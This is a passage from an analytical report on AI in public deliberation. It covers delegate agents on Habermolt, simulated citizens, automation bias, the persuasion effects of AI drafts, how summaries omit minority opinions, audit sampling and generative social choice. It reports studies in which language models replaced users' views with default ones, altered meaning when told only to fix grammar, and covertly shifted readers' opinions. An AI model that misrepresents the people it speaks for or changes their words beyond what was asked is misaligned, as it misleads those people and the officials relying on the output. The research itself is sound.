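The similarity of the opinions gives some reason to doubt that users leave them unchanged because the agents got them right, though that might be the explanation. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider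 range of models, scored 0.747.

These results suggest that the models expressed their default views in place of the users' own. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and similar texts may reflect real agreement. Low and colleagues also caution that they cannot tell which part of the design caused the difference. Still, if the night workers' agents all wrote that public transport should be "reliable and affordable", the city would receive 60 more opinions without learning about the night bus.

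Editing an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not those it has already submitted. Agents on Habermolt have submitted about 15 opinions each on average. If a porter found the same mistake in all 15 of her agent's opinions, she would have to correct each one separately, and she would have more to correct if the agent were busier. The software also doesn't record whether she is correcting the agent or has changed her mind.

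Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the site's deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement or a simple one-step AI summary better represented each user.

| Method | Wins against the simple summary (judge 1 / judge 2) | Score out of 5 for how usable the text is as policy (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
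| One-step summary told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements were the most representative but fairly vague. Low and colleagues see a trade-off between representativeness and specificity, because a statement that names who should act and by when will lose some supporters. However, the judges disagreed so much about the specific summary that its representativeness is hard to assess. They also relied on the agents' profiles and opinions without asking the users, so an agent with a mistaken memory could endorse a statement that its user would reject.

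### Louder agents

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar system at Google DeepMind. An agent interviews a person and then argues on their behalf in a discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts a policy and revises it after each round. In an early experiment with simulated people, 1,000 deliberations about rules for swarms of AI agents all ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers then switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another.

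The measure of a person's influence was how close the group's budget came to what that person wanted. Suppose a night worker wants to spend 40% of the city's transport money on night buses, 30% on lower fares, 20% on cycle lanes and 10% on parking, and the group settles on 25% for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, and subtracting that from 100 gives a similarity score of 80.

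Across 5,947 deliberations with simulated people, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had less than agents on any of the other four models. A resident who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore get more of what she wanted. A city could give everyone the same model, and on Habermolt's evidence this might not reduce diversity much. But when Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with only Gemini models, the differences between models shrank while the effects of the instructions remained.

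They then had 746 people try three processes. Participants preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone, but most would rather take part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their views more when they took part directly, so delegation has a drawback if deliberation is meant to let people reconsider what they think.

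Even in the direct discussion, each person talked to four AI agents and no other humans, so the experiment doesn't show how delegation compares with a real assembly. It also had no condition in which a person was absent, which is the comparison most favourable to delegation. Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious exploration, with agents amplifying what people contribute instead of replacing it.

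### Deliberation without people

A simulated deliberation doesn't represent anyone. Researchers give a language model a set of invented citizens, such as a 45-year-old baker with two children, and have them debate. Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies this way, treat the results as legitimate, and use them to align powerful AI systems with human values. A real baker can correct her own agent, but she can't correct an invented baker in a simulation she has never heard of.

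*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that groups of language models start with about a third of the diversity of human groups. The human groups converged as they talked, while the models' positions stayed the same or moved apart. Giving the models varied personas did not reproduce human dynamics. The paper concludes that a simulated democracy differs in kind from a real one and is not a rough approximation of it.

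*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a simulation with a real deliberative poll and separates three easily confused properties: whether the discussion looks deliberative, whether the agents resemble a population, and whether they change position because of what other agents tell them. Having one of these properties does not show that a simulation has the others. The agents in a simulated assembly might exchange polite reasons and match a survey of the city's residents without showing what those residents would think after several weekends of discussion. Fishkin's case for listening to a random sample depends on being able to infer this from the sample.

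The same paper distinguishes simulating a population from the more modest use of bringing arguments to the surface. An argument can be worth hearing even if a machine produced it. Before the assembly meets, city staff could run a simulation and look for groups the briefing missed. If the simulation produces a hospital night worker, staff can go to the hospital and talk to real ones. Supporters of simulation also suggest using it to train facilitators or to prepare a first draft for public comment in an emergency. They don't want it to decide policy or to excuse organisers from recruiting people who are hard to reach.

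### How thin review can get

Delegation is supposed to solve a shortage of attention, but correcting an agent also takes attention. Suppose the baker's agent joins five deliberations a week and produces an opinion, a ranking and a statement in each. The weekly email features one of those 15 actions. If she reads every email but checks nothing else, she reviews less than 7% of what the agent does in her name.

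Habermolt gives users broad rights to change and reject what their agents write, but the test of support requires that they can do so before it takes effect, and they can't. An opinion counts as soon as the agent submits it, and the user may learn of it days later or never. This does little harm on an experimental website, but if a council allocated money based on the winning statement, the baker's correction could arrive after the vote. Low and colleagues themselves warn that agents could distort collective decisions while creating the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might not notice.

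For a public decision, the baker should at least see the agent's opinion on that issue before anyone relies on it. Her approval of the agent's memory isn't enough, because the same memory could produce a good opinion about night buses and a poor one about parking. The city could text her the opinion in two sentences and count it as her view only if she confirms or corrects it. She could do that during a break, so the agent would still save her most of the work.

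Unconfirmed opinions could still help staff look for missing themes, but the city shouldn't report them as support. If 1,000 agents asked for a night bus and 90 of their users had confirmed the request, the city could report support from 90 residents.

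## Whether participants catch the errors in AI drafts

A baker may confirm her agent's opinion, a resident may criticise a draft, and an assembly member may vote on the final text. These steps protect them only if they notice the errors, and some kinds of error are easier to notice than others.

Participants can recognize when a draft misstates their own views, but they may not notice when it omits someone else's. If a porter asked for one bus at 4 a.m. and the draft says she wants "more frequent buses", she can see the mistake because she knows what she meant. If the draft leaves out the night bus altogether, a driver who never read the porters' comments won't notice that it's missing.

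A draft's framing can also change a reader's view. Suppose the draft describes the night bus as "a subsidised service for a small group". This may well be accurate, since only 60 of 20,000 commenters asked for the bus and it would probably not cover its costs. But a driver who had no opinion beforehand may oppose the bus after reading the description, and then think the description was fair.

The city could use a critique round, a final vote, or provenance links, which connect each claim in a text to the comments it is based on.

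| Error | Critique round | Final vote | Provenance links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | The resident can object if she takes part | She can vote no, but a majority can outvote her | Anyone can compare the sentence with her comment |
| Omission | Somebody who holds the missing view has to take part and notice | Most voters don't know that anything is missing | They help only if the city also lists comments that no sentence uses |
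| Framing | Readers may already have adopted the draft's outlook | The vote comes after the change of mind | Readers can find the original wording if they look for it |

Whether a critique round catches an omission depends partly on luck. Suppose 60 night workers among 20,000 commenters asked for a night bus, and the draft leaves this out. If 300 commenters return to criticise the draft, and the night workers are as likely to return as anyone else, there is a 40% chance that none of the 60 is among them. If each one who returns notices the omission only half the time, the chance that none of them mentions it rises to 64%. At the same rate of noticing, it is still 22% if 1,000 commenters return.

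### Checking one's own words

A language model can introduce misstatements even when nobody asks it to change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models use human feedback to revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. They also moved the essays in a common direction, while people who revised the same essays made smaller and more varied changes.

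In a separate experiment, extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Heavy users noticed some of the change and were more likely to report that the text was not in their own voice. A baker in the city who asks a chatbot to tidy up an angry comment might end up sending a balanced one.

There is a little evidence on how people correct such mistakes. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases on Habermolt, the website where AI agents deliberate for their users, in which a user told an agent how it had misrepresented them. The user saved a new version in nine cases and gave up in the other three. In two of the nine, the user also inserted whole sentences by hand, apparently because the agent's rewrite still missed something. Users commonly complained that the agent had committed to a single position when they wanted it to acknowledge others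 too. One user complained about the style, saying, "I don't even know what this is saying."

These users could usually get a better text after they objected. But the site had emailed users about actions that were especially likely to misrepresent them, so the 12 cases can't show how often people find mistakes without help.

### How far people lean on advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research on the two kinds of error this bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a reviewer accepts the label "bus frequency" for the porter's comment. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag, as when a reviewer never asks about night services because the draft doesn't mention them.

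The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Residents would therefore probably leave some errors uncorrected if a form let them approve a draft with one click but required a written reason for objecting.

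Even people who have already committed to an answer may give it up. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. The porter would probably defend her comment more firmly, because her own opinion on buses is easier to judge than ambiguous faces.

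The evidence is more mixed than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all had experts do tasks suited to their work, and three others with experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

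A resident is an expert on her own comment and has a stake in it. She is more like the online workers when she reviews a summary of the other 19,999 comments. This difference probably makes misstatements easier to catch than omissions, even when people try equally hard.

The KT4D project's finding that people often trust AI output too much is weaker support than the experiments above, because Ohren and colleagues only attribute it to Morisseau and Lima (2024) in a single sentence, without a sample size or an effect size. Other experiments from the project, described in *KT4D* (2025), vary the accuracy of information and whether it comes from an AI, an expert or a layperson. That design can separate trust in AI from trust in anything that sounds expert.

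Participants in KT4D's own workshops noticed omissions, but they had facilitators and a deliberately slowed process, unlike a resident reading a draft alone on her phone.

### When the draft changes the reader

Framing is the hardest error to study by asking people whether a text is fair, because the framing may influence their answer. Experimenters instead give people texts with different slants and measure their opinions afterwards. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both the posts they wrote and the attitudes they reported later.

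A larger 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, had 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools in one of the study's two experiments. Those whose software suggested phrases in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. About 30% of them accepted none of the suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too.

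In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, and those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the positions the suggestions favoured. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the software had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

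These assistants were biased on purpose. A city presumably wouldn't do that, but it could still get a slanted draft by accident. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes research in which language models changed the direction of posts on contested topics even when told to preserve the meaning. When the researchers recreated a feature of the social network X that explains posts, its model Grok was more supportive of pro-life posts than pro-choice ones. They traced the imbalance to one line in X's instructions, which told the model to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A line about "value for money" in the city's prompt could similarly bias every paragraph about the night bus.

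The effect on residents might be smaller than on the participants in these experiments. In the experiment on school testing, people who only read a list of the AI's arguments shifted less than those who wrote with its suggestions, and reading a draft is more like reading the list. Writing a critique with an AI assistant is more like writing with the suggestions, so a city that offers residents such help should be careful about what the assistant suggests.

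Scepticism may not protect readers either. *First Impressions* (2026) gave participants both AI summaries and user reviews, and most said they preferred the reviews. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that emphasised either benefits or harms. About 20% of participants were wrong about whether their search page had included an AI summary, and readers can hardly make allowances for a summary they didn't notice.

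### Endorsement after persuasion

If 34 of the city's 50 assembly members approve an AI draft, it may represent what they already thought, or it may have persuaded them. Revel and Pénigaud distinguish two standards. The mirror criterion is that people should be able to recognise themselves in a representation of the public's views. The reflective criterion is that people should have thought about their aspirations alongside other people's conflicting values. A persuasive draft might seem to meet the mirror criterion only because it has changed people's views.

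*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI can be, from four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about 14 points more than the control conversation did. It beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

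Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If 20 of the 50 assembly members supported a night bus and 30 opposed it, a 48% switch among opponents would move about 14 votes, and the bus would win by 34 to 16. It would also win at the human rates, with 27 to 30 votes in favour. If members vote only at the end, the result can't show whether most of them already supported the bus or were persuaded by the text they read, whoever wrote it.

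This is not necessarily a fault, because deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds. But it matters whether they did so for good reasons, and the results on that are less encouraging. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Members might find a draft that wrongly put the cost of a night bus at £5 million a year as informative as one with the right figure.

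The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which a mediator should not have. It could also argue at length, since the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and the AI's replies averaged 294 words. When the researchers limited it to about the length and speed of a human's replies, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. But those debaters still shifted people's views by almost 10 points, so a short draft could also be persuasive.

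Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A council that acts on an assembly's vote in the same week could therefore adopt a policy that some assembly members will no longer support by the following year.

The Habermas Machine's results are more reassuring, because participants preferred the revised drafts and bias in the statements did not seem to be what changed their minds. Critiques therefore seem to improve texts in ways the critics can recognise. But the people who rated the revisions had read only the statements, not the whole group's opinions, so their ratings cannot be used to establish that the revisions restored what the first drafts had left out.

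Reviewers are better at catching errors when they can see the source material. In the UK trial on disability benefits, they found themes missing from the software's list by reading individual responses.

### What the remedies can do

One simple remedy is to have residents write down their opinions before they see a draft, as the Habermas Machine does. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, since participants in the experiment with faces also answered first and still changed their answers on a third of the trials where the AI disagreed. The early opinions are also useful as a record. If a driver objects to a night bus only after reading the draft, the city can at least ask him why.

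Showing several rival drafts gives readers something to compare. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered two-choice questions and discussed them with a language model that had made its own guess. They moved towards the guess, but less strongly when it was wrong. When the guess was wrong, participants who also saw model-written arguments for each answer were more accurate than those who didn't. This difference in accuracy comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

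Rival drafts are less useful if they have the same faults. The Oxford researchers found that different models tended to push posts in similar directions, so three drafts from three companies might all play down the night bus. The city could ask for one draft that makes the best case for regular commuters and another for people who travel at night. This would help with framing, but somebody would first have to know that the night workers exist.

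The city can estimate what share of a draft's errors reviewers catch by planting some errors of its own. Suppose it plants ten, and reviewers find six of them along with 12 real errors. If reviewers are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found about 60% of the real errors, so the draft had about 20 and about eight remain. But ten planted errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' success rate runs from 26% to 88%, which would put the original number of real errors anywhere between 14 and 46.

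The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones. A wrong bus number is easy to spot, but to test whether reviewers notice omissions, the city would have to remove a whole theme and see whether anyone asks for it. The city should tell reviewers that it has planted errors, and correct those errors before the vote.

The city could also use deliberate mistakes to train residents. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants began with four questions and received feedback as they went. On these questions, a human or AI adviser argued for the right answer either every time or only half the time. A similar exercise would let residents see the city's software make mistakes before they review its draft.

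Comparing an AI summary with a human-written one can help check it, but people should not simply choose the version they like. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), people in Australia read two summaries of part of a medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a clinician. Most preferred the AI's summary, including many who thought AI had written the clinician's. Participants praised its warmer tone and its use of people's names, which have little to do with whether anything is missing. The city would learn more if someone listed the points that appear in only one version and checked them against the comments. This could reveal omissions by the software or the human writer, but it would take a good deal of staff time.

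*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its output was easy compared with doing the task alone, while other research found that explanations can increase over-reliance. This suggests that provenance links could help, because they make checking easy by opening a participant's comment beside the sentence based on it. A page on how the model works may just make people more confident in the draft.

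### An experiment with two slanted drafts

To measure how much participants' critiques correct an AI draft, researchers would need to know what the draft should contain. They could collect 1,000 real comments on a bus plan and have several people read them all and agree on a list of the views expressed, including a few rare ones. They would then prepare two drafts, one slanted towards drivers and the other towards bus users. Each would misstate some participants' views and omit one of the rare views.

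Participants would write down their opinions and then, in groups of five, receive one of the two drafts at random. Some groups would only vote on it. Others would criticise it, see a revision and then vote. Of two further sets of groups, one would also get a rival draft and the other a list of comments the draft did not use. The researchers would count how many errors of each kind the groups corrected and compare the final texts. If groups that started with opposite drafts finished with similar texts, their critiques would have corrected most of the slant. If the texts remained far apart and both kinds of group approved theirs equally, approval would be poor evidence that a text represents participants' opinions.

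If 40% of groups restore the omitted view after an ordinary critique round and 60% do so with the list of unused comments, the researchers would need about 95 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All four conditions would require about 1,900 people, about a third of the number who took part in the Habermas Machine study.

Independent judges who did not know which draft a group had received could then rate how well the final text matched each member's original opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides a model for this, with 3,000 opinions on ten questions and 4,500 judgements of summaries from individual perspectives. A follow-up survey several months later would show whether members still endorsed the text. If those who had moved towards a slanted draft returned to their original opinions, this would suggest the draft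 had persuaded them only briefly, though people can also return to an earlier opinion because they have forgotten good reasons for changing it.

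## What sorting and summarising leave out, and how to measure it

A filter can let through comments that waste the assembly's time or drop comments that the assembly needed. Members complain about the useless comments but not about the missing useful ones, because they never see them. If the invented city's staff adjust the filter in response to complaints, they will probably make it stricter each time. The filter could then wrongly exclude more comments while everyone who uses its output becomes happier with it.

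To find out what is missing, somebody has to start from the comments and look for them in the output. Provenance links go from the output back to the comments. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes software for the EU's consultation on its Digital Fairness Act, which drew 4,325 responses in 2025. The software links every point it extracts to a word-for-word quotation, so a reader can confirm that somebody made the point but cannot tell which points the software missed.

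### 3,000 opinions and 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected written opinions in 2025 from ten groups of 300 people in the United States, with a different question for each group. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping.

Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people rated them, with six raters per summary. Each rater wrote their own opinion before scoring the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with another summary on the same question. None of the raters had contributed to the summaries, so their scores measure how well a summary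 represents other people from the same country, which may differ from how well it represents its contributors.

Human ratings are too expensive for testing many models, so the researchers looked for an automatic judge. They gave general-purpose language models the same instructions as the raters, but the models' scores never correlated above 0.4 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then trained a much smaller model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds per opinion, so it could compare a summary with the city's 20,000 comments in about ten minutes.

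| Correlation between DeliberationJudge and people | The ten original topics | Two new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Approval for use in policy | 0.38 | 0.23 |

DeliberationJudge's performance dropped steeply on two new topics, phones in schools and flexible work, so a city could not rely on it to check a summary about buses without first collecting ratings from its own residents. DeliberationJudge also ranked the five summarising models on representativeness, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking. A random ranking of five models would match people's at least that well about one time in six.

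The researchers used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Summary quality improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The models are all at least a year old, and current ones may handle long inputs better.

### Opinions that summaries cover less well

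To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on the Trump administration's tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The researchers also used software to search for texts whose meaning was unusual compared with others on the same side or theme.

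Every model gave lower representativeness scores to opinions that people considered unusual, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the opinions that the software picked out, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers repeated the software-based test on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so a city probably can't solve the problem just by buying a better model.

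After the researchers' rescaling, a difference of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the raters' five-point scale. This is modest, but it is half the gap between the best and worst models' overall scores. The difference also comes from DeliberationJudge's scores, not from people's ratings. DeliberationJudge agrees only moderately with people, so it might give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains.

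An average gap can't show how many opinions were left out, since the same average could come from many opinions losing a little detail or from a few missing entirely. Not every omission is wrong, either. One of the unusual texts explained how AI helped its writer ferment kombucha, which a summary for policymakers doesn't need to include.

Enríquez and colleagues also cite this study as evidence that summaries depend on the order in which a model receives the comments, but a check of two models in the study's appendix found no consistent effect of order. Nobody had a chance to criticise the study's summaries, so the gap for minority opinions is compatible with the Habermas Machine's results, where minority views gained extra weight after participants' critiques.

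The two ways of finding minority opinions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. People who felt they were in a minority often made fairly ordinary points hesitantly, while people with unusual arguments often didn't realise their arguments were unusual. A city that looks for neglected opinions in only one of these ways will miss many of them.

### Choosing comments without rewriting them

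No later study seems to have repeated the human ratings on this scale, but *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) provides newer evidence on a related task. It compares rules for choosing a few of the participants' own comments for everyone to read, and counts as unrepresented any participant who approves of none of the chosen comments.

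One study used discussions about the right to protest, with 105 to 307 Americans per question. On controversial questions, choosing the most-approved comments represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. To see why, suppose 100 residents discuss transport and the city wants five comments. If 70 drivers approve the same five comments about parking, and 30 bus users approve only a comment about night buses, the five most popular comments leave the 30 bus users unrepresented.

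A rule called justified representation prevents this. If *n* people take part and the city chooses *k* comments, any group of *n*/*k* people who all approve the same comment deserves representation, meaning at least one of them must approve something on the list. Here *n*/*k* is 20, so the 30 bus users qualify. Methods that follow such rules left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had only two or three comments. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) reports that adding justified representation to the ranking of comments on campus protests improved representation without lowering other measures of conversation quality.

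No method in the comparison did best on everything. Hafid and colleagues point out that a novel but very unpopular comment can still be left out under justified representation. They therefore also measure a coverage gap, which is how much the most neglected comment differs from the chosen comment nearest to it, based on who voted for each. The city could use the same measure to find a few extra comments for the assembly, but it would need votes on the comments, which most consultations don't collect. Software had filled in many of the votes in the protest data with predictions, but the findings held in a second dataset, from a virtual British citizens' assembly, where every vote was real.

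### Reading what the filter dropped

The most direct way to measure omission is to read a random sample of what the filter discarded. Suppose the city's next consultation is much larger and the filter discards 20,000 contributions. Staff read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no wrongful exclusions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

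*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the city can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 20,000 is still 200 contributions. If staff had found one wrongful exclusion, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, or more than 300.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every wrongful exclusion they read. If they recognise only 80%, finding none in the sample puts the limit at about 250 contributions instead of 200. It helps if the readers did not build the filter and cannot see why it discarded each comment.

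A sample with no wrongly dropped contributions is much weaker evidence about small groups. If only six of the 300 contributions came from night workers, the 95% upper bound on the share of their discarded contributions that were wrongly dropped is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. At that rate of six in 300, night workers wrote an estimated 400 of all the discarded contributions, so the filter could have wrongly dropped more than 150 of them and still passed.

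| Contributions read from one group, with no wrongful exclusions | Highest rate compatible with this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The city should therefore draw a separate sample from each group it cares about and read a larger share of the rare views. Fifty-nine contributions per group would be enough to rule out a rate above 5%. If a group has only 400 discarded contributions, staff could read them all. At a minute each, this would take less than seven hours and leave no sampling error.

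Oversampling a group distorts the overall rate of wrongful exclusion unless staff correct for it. Suppose they check 400 discarded contributions and find five wrongful exclusions among 100 from night workers and none among 300 from other people. Five out of 400 is 1.25%, but night workers wrote only 2% of all discarded contributions, so the best estimate of the overall rate is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. The city should publish that figure alongside the 5% for night workers, because the overall rate alone would hide theirs.

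The city often won't know who wrote each comment. It could ask people on the form whether they think most residents share their opinion, and use software to flag unusual texts. The 2025 study suggests doing both. Staff could also sample separately by language, and by whether people typed or dictated their comments. The Consultation Analysis Tool's demographic test can't replace these checks, because it covered only themes already on the list.

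Checking only the discarded comments also misses some losses. If the software has filed the 60 requests for a night bus under "bus frequency", they won't be among the discards. To catch this, staff need to sample from all the comments and check whether each sampled comment's main point appears in the briefing. Oversampling matters here too, since a simple random sample of 300 could easily include none of the 60.

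Auditors also need specific criteria to test against. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) sets out seven criteria for selecting arguments in deliberative polls, with audit tests for them.

### A guarantee for groups above a certain size

An audit finds omissions after they happen, while generative social choice, Lazar and Manuali's main example, is designed to prevent some of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) allows the statements on the list to contradict each other.

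Suppose the software writes five statements for 100 residents and assigns 20 residents to each. The aim is a list that satisfies balanced justified representation. The list fails if 20 or more residents would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher, but all have statements they rate below 5. In general, for *n* people and *k* statements, let *u*ᵢ(*a*) be person *i*'s rating of statement *a*, and let *w*(*i*) be the statement assigned to that person. A list fails if there is a group *S*, a statement *a* and a rating *t* such that

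|*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, and for everyone in *S*, *u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *t* and *u*ᵢ(*w*(*i*)) < *t*

The alternative *a* can be any statement that someone could write, so a list can't pass merely because nobody proposed a night bus. The guarantee is limited, though, because if one of 20 night workers gets a statement she rates at 5, the other 19 are too few to object.

The software sends the language model two kinds of query. One asks it to predict how a particular person would rate a particular statement. The other asks it to write the statement whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible, so that 20 people like it a lot even if the rest don't. The software assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, then repeats the process with the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that the list satisfies the guarantee if the model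 answers every query perfectly.

GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did poorly at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers formed the groups with clustering software and used GPT-4o only to write the statements.

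In August 2024, the researchers ran a test in which 100 Americans wrote at length about their views on abortion policy. The software produced three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against and one in between. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximise the average rating. The 84% who felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented were counted under this matching. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write five statements in a single step, and that list reached 78%. Much of the good result may therefore have come from the use of five varied statements and a favourable matching.

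To look for violations, the researchers checked each list against the statements on the other. A violation would take a group of 20 people with a complaint, but the largest such group had five people for the generative social choice list and nine for the simpler list. All five gave the top rating to a statement that called for criminalising abortion in every case, which was not on the generative social choice list. A list can therefore meet the guarantee and still leave out a small minority's view.

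The invented city's night workers would be in the same position. With 20,000 commenters and five statements, a group needs 4,000 people to qualify, and a group of 60 would qualify only if the list had at least 334 statements.

### What wrong predictions cost

In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice* with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. Each group can then claim a share of the words in proportion to its size. If the city's briefing has 5,000 words, the 20,000 commenters get a quarter of a word each, and the 60 night workers get 15 between them, which is enough for "Hospital and bakery staff have no bus between midnight and five and want one."

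The sequel also works out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. Four kinds of error matter:

- Predicted ratings can be up to β points too high or too low.
- People can like the model's statement up to δ points less than they should.
- The statement may attract only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would.
- The model may use only a fraction μ of the word limit it gets.

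A group then needs to be 1/(γμ) times as large to be guaranteed representation, and its members can get statements they rate up to 2β + δ points lower than the alternative. β counts twice because the model may overrate the statement it picks and underrate a better one.

Suppose predictions can be wrong by one point, γ is 0.8 and the model makes no other errors. The 14-word sentence about the night bus needs 56 supporters with a perfect model but 70 with these errors, so the 60 night workers lose their guarantee. Even in a group of 70, a porter who would rate that sentence 6 could get one she rates 4.

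Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the worst-case loss of 2β + δ points, so improving this guarantee requires better predictions. Results in simulations were considerably better than the worst case. But β must cover the largest prediction error, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 is too low to use as β. If GPT-4o predicts least accurately for people who write in non-standard English, they also have the weakest guarantee.

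The researchers tested their software, which also uses GPT-4o, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods on all four sets. However, the ratings used in this comparison came from GPT-4o with a different prompt, because the researchers could not ask the original writers. The two prompts' predictions correlated fairly weakly, so at least one prompt must predict people's ratings poorly.

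Fish and colleagues recommend checking the list with real votes instead of predictions. Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as on the software's list, and the city would adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation. Only groups above the required size could block the list.

### Campaigns and machine-written comments

Any method that gives groups space in proportion to their size depends on an accurate count. If somebody sends the city 1,000 invented comments against the night bus, those comments could take up 238 of the briefing's 5,000 words and reduce the real night workers' share to 14.

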